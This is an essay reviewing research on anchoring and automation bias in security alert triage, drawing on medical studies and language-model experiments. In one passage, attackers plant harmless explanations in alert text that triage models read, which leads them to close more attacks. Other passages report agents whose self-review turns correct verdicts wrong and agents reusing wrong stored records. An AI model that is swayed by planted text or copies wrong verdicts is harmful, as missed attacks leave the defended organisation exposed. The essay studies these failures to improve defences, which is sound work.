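*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. The whole gap was an error because the wheel provided no information about the UN. Ten benign verdicts on similar past alerts do provide information, so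 only the weight an analyst gives them beyond the benchmark is an error.

People can also anchor on their own first thoughts. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest. An analyst without a history display could anchor on the alert's title or severity, so hiding the history wouldn't fully prevent anchoring.

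Tversky and Kahneman explain anchoring by saying that people start from the first value and adjust it too little. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2006) studied anchors that people think of themselves and concluded that people stop adjusting when they reach a plausible value. For example, an analyst might accept any probability of attack between 15% and 60% for Jane's login once her account starts forwarding mail. That analyst would stop at 15% after starting from 9%, but at 60% after starting from 90%.

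In the 1990s, the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler developed another account, based on selective recall. When people consider whether an answer is right, they recall facts that fit it and then judge from those facts. An analyst who reads "benign" thinks of holidays and new phones, checks for those, and may never open Jane's mail settings.

The two accounts imply different mistakes. An analyst who adjusts too little sees the forwarding rule but underrates it, while one who recalls selectively may not find it. An experiment in which participants are given all the evidence can't detect the second mistake.

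### Related biases, and one that works the other way

Availability bias means judging something more likely because examples come to mind easily. An analyst who spent Monday dealing with a stolen password may escalate an ordinary holiday login on Tuesday because theft is the first explanation that occurs to them.

Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. Cybersecurity Magazine's *Overcoming biases in cyber security problem analysis and decision making* gives the example of a SOC team that assumes an intruder got in by phishing, so it keeps looking for signs of phishing and overlooks the identity logs. Similarly, an analyst who suspects Jane is on holiday might check only her travel bookings. This is very close to the selective-recall account of anchoring, and I doubt anyone could reliably tell the two apart by watching an analyst work.

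The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as over-relying on a machine's output while discounting information that contradicts it. For example, the software recommends closing Jane's alert, and the analyst closes it even though the forwarding rule is on the same screen. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Escalating an alert often takes more work than closing it, so analysts may be less likely to correct a wrong "benign" verdict than a wrong "malicious" one.

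Contrast shifts judgement away from the earlier case. Jane's forwarding rule may look minor next to a past alert in which an intruder copied the whole customer database, but alarming next to ten routine logins. A past attack could therefore make one analyst more suspicious through anchoring and another less suspicious through contrast. An experiment that only compared averages might then find no effect.

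Researchers need precise definitions to count these biases. In *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* (2012), Crowley, Legowski and colleagues had 71 trainees and junior pathologists diagnose skin diseases from digital slides, entering their findings and hypotheses as they went. The software recorded anchoring when a participant named a disease, then entered findings that didn't support it, and kept it anyway. It recorded availability when a participant saw two cases of one disease in a row and wrongly diagnosed the same disease in the third case.

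In a median of 5.9% of cases, participants anchored on an early hypothesis and reached a diagnosis that their findings didn't support. In 5.3%, they also started with an early hypothesis but reached a diagnosis that their findings did support. An early hypothesis was therefore about as likely to end in a supported diagnosis as in an unsupported one. Availability bias appeared in a median of 20% of the cases where it was possible, but nobody checked how often participants would have made the same mistake without the two earlier cases.

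### Doctors who had just seen a similar case

*‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) reports a set of experiments that included that check, with 91 residents (doctors in specialist training) at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. Half trained for two hours on diseases that cause jaundice, and the others on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. For each case, the residents listed the findings for and against every plausible diagnosis, any expected findings that were missing, and the features that best distinguished the diseases. They then compared their lists with experts' answers.

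A week later, in what they thought was a separate study, the residents rated how likely the diagnoses given for some cases were to be correct. One of these cases was either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled hepatitis and three resembled bowel disease, but all six had other causes.

Residents who had trained on those diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on the cases that resembled the one they had just seen, compared with 0.24 for untrained residents (p = 0.004). The untrained residents also wrongly repeated the earlier diagnosis twice as often. Mamede and colleagues conclude that the training protected residents against availability bias.

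Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Each resident trained on only one group of diseases, so the residents whom the paper calls "not immunised" had trained on the diseases in their other three cases. Sorting the average scores by training gives this:

| | After a similar case | No similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on these diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Trained on the other diseases | 0.24 | 0.36 |

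Training raised scores by 0.16 after a similar case and by 0.05 otherwise. If it protected specifically against the bias, the first gain should be reliably larger than the second. The paper's overall comparison of "immunised" and "non-immunised" residents effectively tests this, and the result wasn't significant (p = 0.17). The training did improve residents' diagnosis of these diseases (p = 0.02), including when a misleading case came first. For a SOC, this improvement may matter more than whether it counts as resistance to bias.

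*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) measured knowledge instead of teaching it. Sixty-two residents in Rotterdam diagnosed eight cases, four of which resembled cases they had just seen. For each of 24 findings, they then had up to two seconds to say whether it belonged to a given disease. The researchers split the residents at the median by how well they recognised the distinguishing features.

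The less knowledgeable half of the residents wrongly repeated an earlier diagnosis in an average of 0.97 of the four similar cases, compared with 0.35 for the more knowledgeable half (p = 0.001). Residents who hadn't seen the earlier cases gave the same wrong diagnoses in an average of 0.61 and 0.52 cases, respectively. The earlier cases therefore seem to have misled only the less knowledgeable residents, and the increase in their errors was of borderline significance (p = 0.06). The paper reports these errors rather than overall accuracy. Knowledge was not randomly assigned, so residents who knew the features may also have been better diagnosticians in other ways.

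The largest of the three experiments found no significant bias. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) used the same method with 117 residents at two Dutch hospitals and one American one. Residents rated six correct diagnoses, including two meant to mislead them on later cases, and then diagnosed eight new cases. They were not significantly more likely to give a misleading diagnosis after seeing it in a similar case. Staal and colleagues suggest that the cases had so many possible causes that residents had to think analytically. That could be right, but the effect may also just be small.

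None of the three experiments, which included 270 residents in total, found a significant overall effect of having just seen a similar case. An earlier experiment by Mamede's group (2010) found the bias in second-year residents but not first-year residents. A single remembered case probably misleads some doctors, but not consistently.

Staal and colleagues also found that residents spent less time on correct diagnoses (115 seconds on average) than on wrong ones (129 seconds). Residents who were more confident overall were barely more accurate than the rest. If analysts are similar, a SOC can't identify the anchored ones by looking for quick or confident decisions.

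### Pathologists with an AI's estimate on the screen

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested an anchor that people could see while making their judgements. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task while seeing an AI's estimate, example images and markings of the cells the AI had detected. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

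With the AI's help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side in agreement with it, which Rosbach and colleagues count as automation bias. In 29 assessments, the AI's advice led an expert to correct a mistake.

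The experts' estimates improved on average, but when they changed sides to agree with the AI, they were wrong more often than right. This matters for triage, where the analyst must choose between closing an alert and escalating it. The 7% automation bias rate is hard to interpret. It looks low partly because its denominator includes assessments where automation bias was impossible, since the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. It could also be too high, because some experts might have switched sides on a second look without any AI, and no group repeated the task unaided.

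To measure anchoring, researchers often calculate

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

This measure is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model based on the same idea. It gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. With these weights, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end at about 29%, on the other side of the threshold.

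They call this moderate anchoring, but it could equally be good judgement, since research they cite puts the sensible weight on independent advice at about 0.5. The experts gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, although part of this difference would appear anyway because people tend to improve on an unusually bad first estimate. The weight of 0.30 on worse advice is the best evidence of bias here, but it is an error only if the experts could have known that the advice was worse.

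The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. Experts made 19 harmful switches in each condition, but their average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points instead of 19.4). Reliance on the AI fell with experience, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each step up through four experience bands, or about 0.18 from the least to the most experienced people. Relying less on the AI protects experts from bad advice but can also make them reject good advice.

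### From remembered patients to alerts on a screen

The residents had to remember the earlier case, while an analyst with a history display can see the past alerts and their verdicts. Ease of recall should therefore matter less, and anchoring and automation bias probably better describe what could go wrong. A verdict that stays on the screen might influence the analyst more than a remembered one. But the analyst can also compare the two alerts line by line and notice that only one involves mail forwarding, which is harder to do from memory.

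The medical experiments also made the earlier case useless as evidence. Residents could infer nothing about the next patient from a hepatitis patient in a supposedly separate study, and the researchers had chosen only look-alikes with different diseases. In a SOC, most alerts that resemble harmless ones are harmless, so judging by resemblance, which misled some residents, would often give analysts the right answer. The error rates from these experiments would therefore exaggerate the harm of showing past alerts in ordinary use, though perhaps not for the rare attack that looks like a routine login.

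The problem is probably worse for analysts because they have to search for evidence, whereas the residents read case descriptions that contained everything they needed. Mamede and colleagues expect bias to do more harm when doctors must gather the facts themselves. They cite research showing that doctors with a wrong first hypothesis are more likely to miss critical information and to read neutral findings as support for it.

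The pathology study is closer to triage because the anchor was on the screen and time was short. But the AI had assessed the same image as the expert, whereas a past verdict is about a different alert and usually deserves less weight. Rosbach and colleagues note that, in practice, time pressure comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a countdown on each one.

No controlled study appears to have isolated the anchoring effect of showing past alerts to security analysts. *Cry Wolf* (2020) presented an open-source platform for experiments on analysts and announced a study of anchoring for that summer, but no results seem to have followed. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* used the same type of alert but varied the share of false alarms, not the past alerts shown. Much of the evidence of anchoring in cybersecurity is about attackers. *Evidence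 of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions* (2025) mentions signs of anchoring in transcripts of simulated attacks, and warns that such studies are often small or analysed after the fact.

*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) tested four working analysts, but on how software selects and orders their alerts. Three of them escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of the alerts in the same unranked queue. With differences that large, an experiment that showed similar past alerts to a few analysts and withheld them from a few others would mostly measure differences between individuals.

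In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), SOC staff ranked over-reliance on language models as a bigger concern than the models' invented facts. The paper proposes comparing junior and senior analysts with and without a model's help under time pressure. This would be useful, but it would not show how past verdicts affect analysts' judgement.

### Knowing the differences, or knowing about bias

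General warnings about bias have a poor record in medicine. Mamede and colleagues report that courses on reasoning and its pitfalls made doctors more aware of bias but largely failed to reduce their errors. Staal and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy did not improve with a tool for slowing down, general checklists against bias or training in deliberate self-checking. Asking doctors to reflect on a particular case while they diagnosed it worked better, and reduced the bias in the 2010 experiment.

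Reflection may help only if the person has some relevant knowledge. In the Rotterdam experiment, residents spent about four seconds longer on average on a case when they had just seen a similar one, but only the less knowledgeable half tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis. An analyst who reads "beware of anchoring" and pauses over Jane's login still has to know to look for a mail-forwarding rule.

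Teaching analysts how look-alike alerts differ therefore seems more promising than warning them about bias. The evidence is modest, since one experiment taught the distinguishing features, the other only measured knowledge of them, and neither compared teaching them with giving a general warning. A SOC could copy the Brazilian exercise cheaply. Analysts would take pairs of similar alerts, such as one from a holiday login and one from a stolen password. For each explanation, they would list the evidence for it, the evidence against it and any expected evidence that is missing, then compare their lists with a senior colleague's.

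The Brazilian residents took their test only a week after the training, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The benefit also applied to the diseases they had studied, which suggests that analysts would need separate practice for each common type of alert. Unlike diseases, intruders can change their methods to avoid detection. An intruder who learns that analysts look for forwarding rules can read Jane's mail without setting one up, so the SOC would have to keep revising its examples.

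## When a language model reads the past alerts

A language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) may read the similar past alerts and write a verdict before an analyst opens the new alert. As with any recommendation based on past alerts, an analyst who sees the model's benign verdict above a list of benign closures may count the same evidence twice. The overlap is especially easy to miss here because the model's written reason may mention only Jane Doe's travel and her laptop, not the past alerts.

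No published test appears to have switched the verdicts on real past security alerts and measured how a model's triage changed. The closest experiment is about refunds and insurance claims.

### Switching the decisions on three past cases

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave language models a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases. They changed either the recorded decisions or the facts of the past cases and kept the request the same. They wrote requests for nine paraphrased real policies and kept 65 close calls, which their main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had approved in one, two or three of four tries without past cases.

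In one of these, a customer wants a refund for a game bought 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than 2 hours but allows discretion, and an update had removed the multiplayer mode that the shop advertised. DeepSeek approved the refund in one of six tries when shown no past cases. It never approved the refund when shown three near-copies of the request recorded as denied, and always did when the same three were recorded as approved.

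Across the 65 requests, switching the three decisions from deny to approve raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On a separate set of invented policies, the increase was 53.7 points for DeepSeek and about 31 for both Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced its increase on the invented policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points, although it also approved far fewer requests overall when it reasoned.

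The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. This table gives DeepSeek's approval rates on the real policies:

| Recorded decisions | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The top row is 38.5 points higher than the bottom row in one column and 44.9 points higher in the other, an average of 41.7. The middle row isolates the effect of the cases' facts by leaving out the recorded decisions. In that row, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 points lower beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial. A request with 3 hours of play may look worse next to three requests with less than 2 hours, much as contrast can affect people's judgement.

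The highest approval rate, 73.6%, comes from past cases that deserved denial but were wrongly labelled as approved. If closing an alert is like approving a request, the equivalent is an attack that a colleague closed as benign. Both effects then favour closing the new alert, since the old one looks at least as bad and somebody apparently decided it was fine. When the past cases are correctly labelled, the effects partly cancel, so the two approval rates are only 15.4 points apart (44.1% and 28.7%). Both are below DeepSeek's 55.1% approval rate without any past cases.

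The facts affected even requests that people would approve, so their effect isn't only a useful correction. Good past cases could reveal what a weak request lacks, but that should mostly affect requests that deserve denial. Three people judged 40 of the requests, and the effect was about the same on those they would approve (24.6 points) as on those they would deny (23.3). With about 20 requests in each group, the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

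### Near-copies and clear cases

The past cases in that experiment were copies of the request with one to five details changed. Yao and colleagues also did a second run that included cases written for a different request under the same policy. In that run, switching the past decisions moved approval by 42.7 points with the near-copies but only 9.0 points with the other request's cases, and the interval around 9.0 reaches zero. The effect of the facts shrank much less, from 29.0 to 22.3 points.

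A search that matches only on the detector would often return alerts of the second kind. A search that compares many details would return more near-copies, so improving the search could make the model depend more on old verdicts. That dependence is reasonable when the verdicts are right, since a near-copy is also the best precedent, but it makes a wrong verdict on a near-copy particularly harmful.

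Switching the decisions on past cases had a small or undetected effect on DeepSeek's clear cases. Approval changed by −0.3 points on the 44 cases it always denied without help, and by 9.8 points, with an interval that includes zero, on the 51 it always approved. But these tests used another request's past cases, which have little effect even on close calls. Luna decided 45 of the original requests the same way six times out of six without past cases, yet switching the decisions on near-copies moved its approval rate on those requests by 27.2 points. A model that gives the same answer every time without past cases can therefore still be influenced by them.

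Past cases also sometimes helped the model. On 24 cases where simple arithmetic gives the answer, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with correctly labelled ones and 81.2% with wrongly labelled ones. The difference between correct and wrong labels wasn't statistically significant, but there is no sign here that hiding all past cases from the model would make it more accurate.

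### Deciding the old cases again

If wrong verdicts are the problem, a model could decide each past case again from its facts and show the new decision instead of the stored one. Yao and colleagues tested this on a store of 468 past cases for their invented policies. They reversed a quarter of the stored decisions, either at random or among the cases that the search ranked highest. DeepSeek or Haiku then checked the retrieved cases, either examining each one separately or screening them together and examining only some more closely.

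The researchers decided in advance that checking should remove at least 70% of the shift that wrong labels cause in new decisions when the store contains random errors. It removed an estimated 31–50%, and the reduction was not clearly above zero in any of the four versions. This measure also counts shifts caused by the checker's own mistakes.

A later analysis counted only movement towards the reversed decisions, in percentage points:

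| What DeepSeek saw | Random errors | Errors in top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored decisions, with an instruction to work each one out again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Stored decisions, majority of four tries | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| Facts only | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Decisions from a checker (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |

Checking removed most of the influence of the wrong records. Taking a majority of four answers removed almost none, because all four were based on the same wrong records. The 16.7-point shift with facts alone probably reflects the loss of the correct decisions, since DeepSeek shifted about as far (18.6 points) with no past cases at all. The wrong decisions can't explain it, because DeepSeek never saw them in that condition.

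But the checkers also introduced errors. With a store that contained no mistakes, using a checker changed 21.6–30.4% of DeepSeek's decisions, compared with 14.7% when the researchers just asked it again. This increase was statistically clear for only one of the four versions. The test also favoured DeepSeek as a checker, because it had already decided most of the stored cases consistently.

Having a model decide past cases again would be harder in a SOC than at a refund desk. The refund cases contained all the facts, but a closed alert may contain little more than the original notice. If an analyst closed it after phoning the user but didn't note the call, a model working from the record could replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

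### An earlier verdict on the same item

Sometimes a model sees an earlier verdict on the item it is judging, such as a reopened alert or one that another model has already triaged. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using eight models that graded 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score. They had picked that score at random from below 4, so it contained no information about quality. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades as a result, by 0.03 to 0.71 points on average.

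They then used real data from a system that checks whether marketing messages comply with the rules. People had supplied the correct labels. Of 222 messages that an older model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% correctly when it didn't see the older model's label, but only 11.3% when it did. In a second group, it classified 167 messages correctly without an earlier label. When shown a wrong label, it adopted it for 17 of them (10.2%).

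Telling the model to ignore earlier scores had mixed results. In that second group, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy. In a grading test on a single text, the score dropped about as much with the warning (0.46 points) as without it (0.43), and asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that leaving out the irrelevant score is the direct safeguard. But an old verdict on a similar alert is relevant, so leaving it out deprives the model of useful information, and their experiment doesn't measure the effect of that loss.

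Models also differ in how they respond to a suggested verdict. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested models that look for security flaws in software and found that most moved towards the suggestion. The GPT model moved away from it, and a Mistral model changed direction depending on how firmly the researchers worded it. A SOC can't assume that results for one model apply to the next one its vendor installs.

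### How triage agents fail without any history

A language model can also close alerts from real attacks because it investigated badly, and those closures then enter the record. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five common designs for an AI agent that searches logs and triages alerts. All five used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and were run on 1,247 alerts from a recorded enterprise simulation, including 225 from a staged attack. The agents could look up other alerts but not anyone's verdicts on them. Every design closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

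Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Some attacks may leave fewer traces, but an agent can also find nothing because it searched for the wrong thing. Four of the five designs found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though closing an alert ends the investigation.

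Asking the agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate overall. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions during its review but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The first design made most of its changes without any new evidence.

The researchers then built a system in which one agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. It missed only 3.1% of the attacks. Most of this improvement seems to come from better investigation. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 50, as many as the full system. Adding the other two agents reduced needless escalations from five to one. In a second simulated attack, the system missed one alert because the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only in that alert,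 and all three agents agreed on the wrong verdict.

Newer models do better on some tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 attacks and 46 of 50 false alarms. But the test gave the model the relevant network recording, so it didn't have to decide where to look. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) used more recent Gemini models in a simulation of a large technology company. The models removed 90% of the false alarms they received, but also closed 31–44% of the attacks. They closed more attacks when the attacker had planted a harmless explanation in a text field that the model read. If a SOC stores that text with the closed alert, it could also mislead a model that reads the alert later.

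### Tests with real alerts

*REFINE* comes closest to testing how history influences the judgement of real security alerts. For each of four types of alert at a large company, it gave a language model 100 past alerts with the analysts' decisions, then tested the model on 150 later ones. The model used one of three methods to turn the past decisions into written instructions for itself. It didn't see similar past alerts beside each new one.

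For alerts about suspicious programs on a computer, the model without history escalated 77.3% of the later alerts that analysts had escalated. With instructions that two existing methods, GEPA and ACE, derived from the history, it escalated only 49.0% and 58.0% of them. Its overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 72.0% to 73.0% with GEPA and 75.3% with ACE, because it also closed more of the harmless alerts. A SOC that looked only at accuracy would therefore think the history had helped.

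Both methods also missed more phishing, but ACE caught more thefts of login credentials than the model did without history. REFINE's own method rejects any instructions that would have made the model miss a threat among the past alerts. It caught every threat in three of the four types and 80.7% of the suspicious programs, but in some cases it escalated more harmless alerts. All these figures count the analysts' decisions as correct, so a model that spotted an attack the analysts had missed would be marked wrong.

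Other tests on real alerts don't settle the question. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used investigations from working SOCs but stopped its agents from carrying information between alerts, so that answers couldn't leak from one to the next. *Memoir* (Guan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did use past false alarms, from tools that scan code for weaknesses. Its system stores the reason earlier alerts were false, then checks whether that reason holds for the new code before counting it. The outage system in *Diviner* similarly works from short summaries of past incidents instead of full reports.

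Memoir scored 98.8% on a measure that combines how many of the false alarms it found with how often it was right when it called an alert false. Nearly 96% of the alerts in the full dataset were false, so a program that called every alert false would score about 97.8% and find no weaknesses. Checking the old reason is still a sensible design, but this score is poor evidence that the check protects against missed attacks.

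### One wrong closure and two benign verdicts

AI agents do reuse wrong records. *MemGuard* (2026), a study of agents that store lessons from earlier tasks, traced 22 records that an automated checker had wrongly accepted. Agents later retrieved 18 of them, and 12 influenced what an agent did.

Suppose an intruder logged in to Jane's colleague Omar's account last month and set up mail forwarding, and a hurried analyst closed the alert as benign. Jane's login now looks almost identical. A language model finds Omar's alert and labels Jane's benign. The analyst handling Jane's alert reads the model's label, sees Omar's closed alert underneath and agrees.

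Suppose, using invented numbers, that Jane's login has a 50% chance of being an attack, after giving the old record its proper weight. Judging only from the current evidence, the model and the analyst would each call an attack benign 20% of the time and a harmless login benign 80% of the time. If they judge independently, both call an attack benign 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and a harmless login benign 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Both calling it benign is therefore 16 times as likely if the login is harmless, which lowers the chance of an attack from 50% to about 6%.

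Now suppose that each of them has a 60% chance of simply following Omar's record, and otherwise judges from the evidence as before. The chance that either one says "benign" becomes

for an attack: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%

for a harmless login: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92%

Both now call an attack benign 46% of the time and a harmless login benign 85% of the time. They are less than twice as likely to agree on "benign" when the login is harmless as when it is an attack, so their agreement only lowers the chance of an attack to 35%. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a needless escalation, an alert should be escalated when the chance of an attack is above about 9%. These two benign verdicts therefore don't justify closing the alert, although two separate ones would.

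This calculation assumes that the analyst decides independently whether to follow Omar's record. An analyst who just accepts the model's verdict adds no evidence, so the chance of an attack stays at 42%, the same as with the model's verdict alone. In all three situations, the screen shows a benign verdict from the model, another from the analyst and a closed alert that seems to support both.

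## Deciding what to display and at what moment

In the last example, the analyst saw the model's benign verdict and Omar's closed alert before weighing the evidence about Jane Doe's login. A designer could delay those verdicts, leave them out or add the reasons behind them. Researchers have tested delays in other fields, but most advice on what a history display should contain comes from interviews or inference.

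### Before, beside or after the analyst's first judgement

The software can show past alerts before the new one, beside it, or only after the analyst records a provisional verdict. Radiologists face the same choice with a patient's history and earlier reports. *Errors in Radiology* warns that a radiologist who doesn't know about a patient's radiotherapy can misread the lung damage it causes. It still advises looking at the images first, because clinical information can lead radiologists to report problems that aren't there. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* advises reading earlier reports last, because a mistake copied from one can pass from examination to examination.

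*Let us talk about mistakes* gives the same advice about earlier reports, but to counter anchoring it recommends gathering all the findings before making a diagnosis. A radiologist can do both by interpreting the images, then reading the history, and only then deciding. This is expert advice, though, and the experimental evidence for it is mixed.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and suggested replacements. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on their group. Researchers call such steps cognitive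 forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before accepting advice.

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% with a forcing function. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but it was 49% among people without any AI. The three forcing functions gave similar results, so deciding first wasn't clearly better than just waiting.

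Overall accuracy barely changed, at 56% with immediate advice and 57% with a forcing function. Since people handled wrong suggestions better with the forcing function, the averages imply that their accuracy on correct suggestions fell, from about 72% to 67%. Buçinca and colleagues don't report this difference.

People also found the forcing functions more complex (2.95 vs. 2.64 out of 5). Trust, willingness to use the system, and over-reliance each fell significantly only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. In a SOC, the analysts who benefit most from the delay could therefore also complain the most.

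Professionals may ignore advice that arrives after they have formed a judgement. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw an AI's assessment immediately, and eight saw it after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. After seeing the AI's assessment, the second group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, although the AI was more accurate than they were. The two groups took about the same time and were about equally accurate (91% and 90%), but the second group found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% for the first group.

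In a mammography experiment with six breast radiologists, by contrast, making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice gave little protection against wrong advice. The researchers made some of the advice wrong without telling the radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making a judgement. When they judged first, they switched from a correct judgement to the wrong advice in 33.9%. The first figure probably overstates the harm of early advice, because it can include mistakes that the radiologists would have made anyway. According to *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, highlighting the areas that had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates, a far larger effect than that of the order.

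Newer tests haven't settled the matter. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. People who could ask ChatGPT from the start got 48.8% right, while those who first had a chance to answer alone got 66.7% and asked ChatGPT for help about twice as often. Because ChatGPT's answers were always right, the experiment shows that the second group made more use of good advice, but not whether they would resist bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing functions did not reduce bias from an AI's recommendations.

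AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a laboratory study in which students searched images for targets with the help of detection software. When the software hid its findings until a student had selected an area, performance improved slightly if targets were rare, but not if they were common. This small result is especially relevant to security analysts because attacks are rare.

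A reasonable compromise for costly alerts is to show facts from past alerts immediately, but recorded outcomes only after the analyst gives a provisional verdict. The analyst would learn early that, for example, a phone call settled similar cases, but wouldn't yet know how those cases ended. The software could then ask whether the outcomes change the verdict and why, to make them harder to ignore. This approach is an inference, since none of these experiments split the history this way.

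### Keeping the verdict hidden until then

A delay only works if the analyst can't learn the verdict some other way. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a list of examinations that showed the AI's "normal" labels before radiologists opened any of them. Some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations in the AI-supported software, then switched to other software for the rest. A SOC queue sorted by a score like AACT's, which depends partly on past outcomes, gives analysts a similar hint. The SOC can't remove this hint completely because it needs to put urgent alerts first.

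The software should delay both benign and malicious precedents, although benign ones seem more dangerous to show early. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly called the images clear. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), apparently covering the same study, reports that they handled wrong "positive" flags well. But if the software delayed only benign precedents and showed malicious ones immediately, an analyst who saw nothing would know that there were no malicious ones.

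The provisional verdict should include "unsure" as an option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%. If past verdicts have the same effect, analysts are more likely to admit uncertainty before they see those verdicts.

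### Facts, outcomes and reasons

Hiding past verdicts prevents analysts from copying them, and novices using ContextBuddy did well with selected evidence and no past verdicts. But hiding verdicts also hides the base rate, which is how often similar alerts had each outcome. Showing past outcomes with their reasons keeps that information and lets analysts check whether the reasons still apply.

Soroko and colleagues drew five recommendations from their firewall study, but didn't test them:

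1. Give every comment the same structure: the alert and the software's recommendation, who handled it, what they decided, when and why, and how it turned out if known.
2. Prefer past incidents that involve the same device over ones that only share the type of alert.
3. Link each comment to the data from the original incident.
4. Include colleagues' qualifications, such as their position and experience.
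5. Let users respond to comments or rate them.

The first recommendation separates the decision from the outcome, which is useful because many records are evidence only of the decision. The third lets an analyst check a colleague's guess against the logs.

Matching on the same device or account would find alerts from Jane's earlier trips, but an intruder may also have used her account before. If an analyst wrongly closed the alert about that intrusion, it could become the top match for an alert about a second intrusion.

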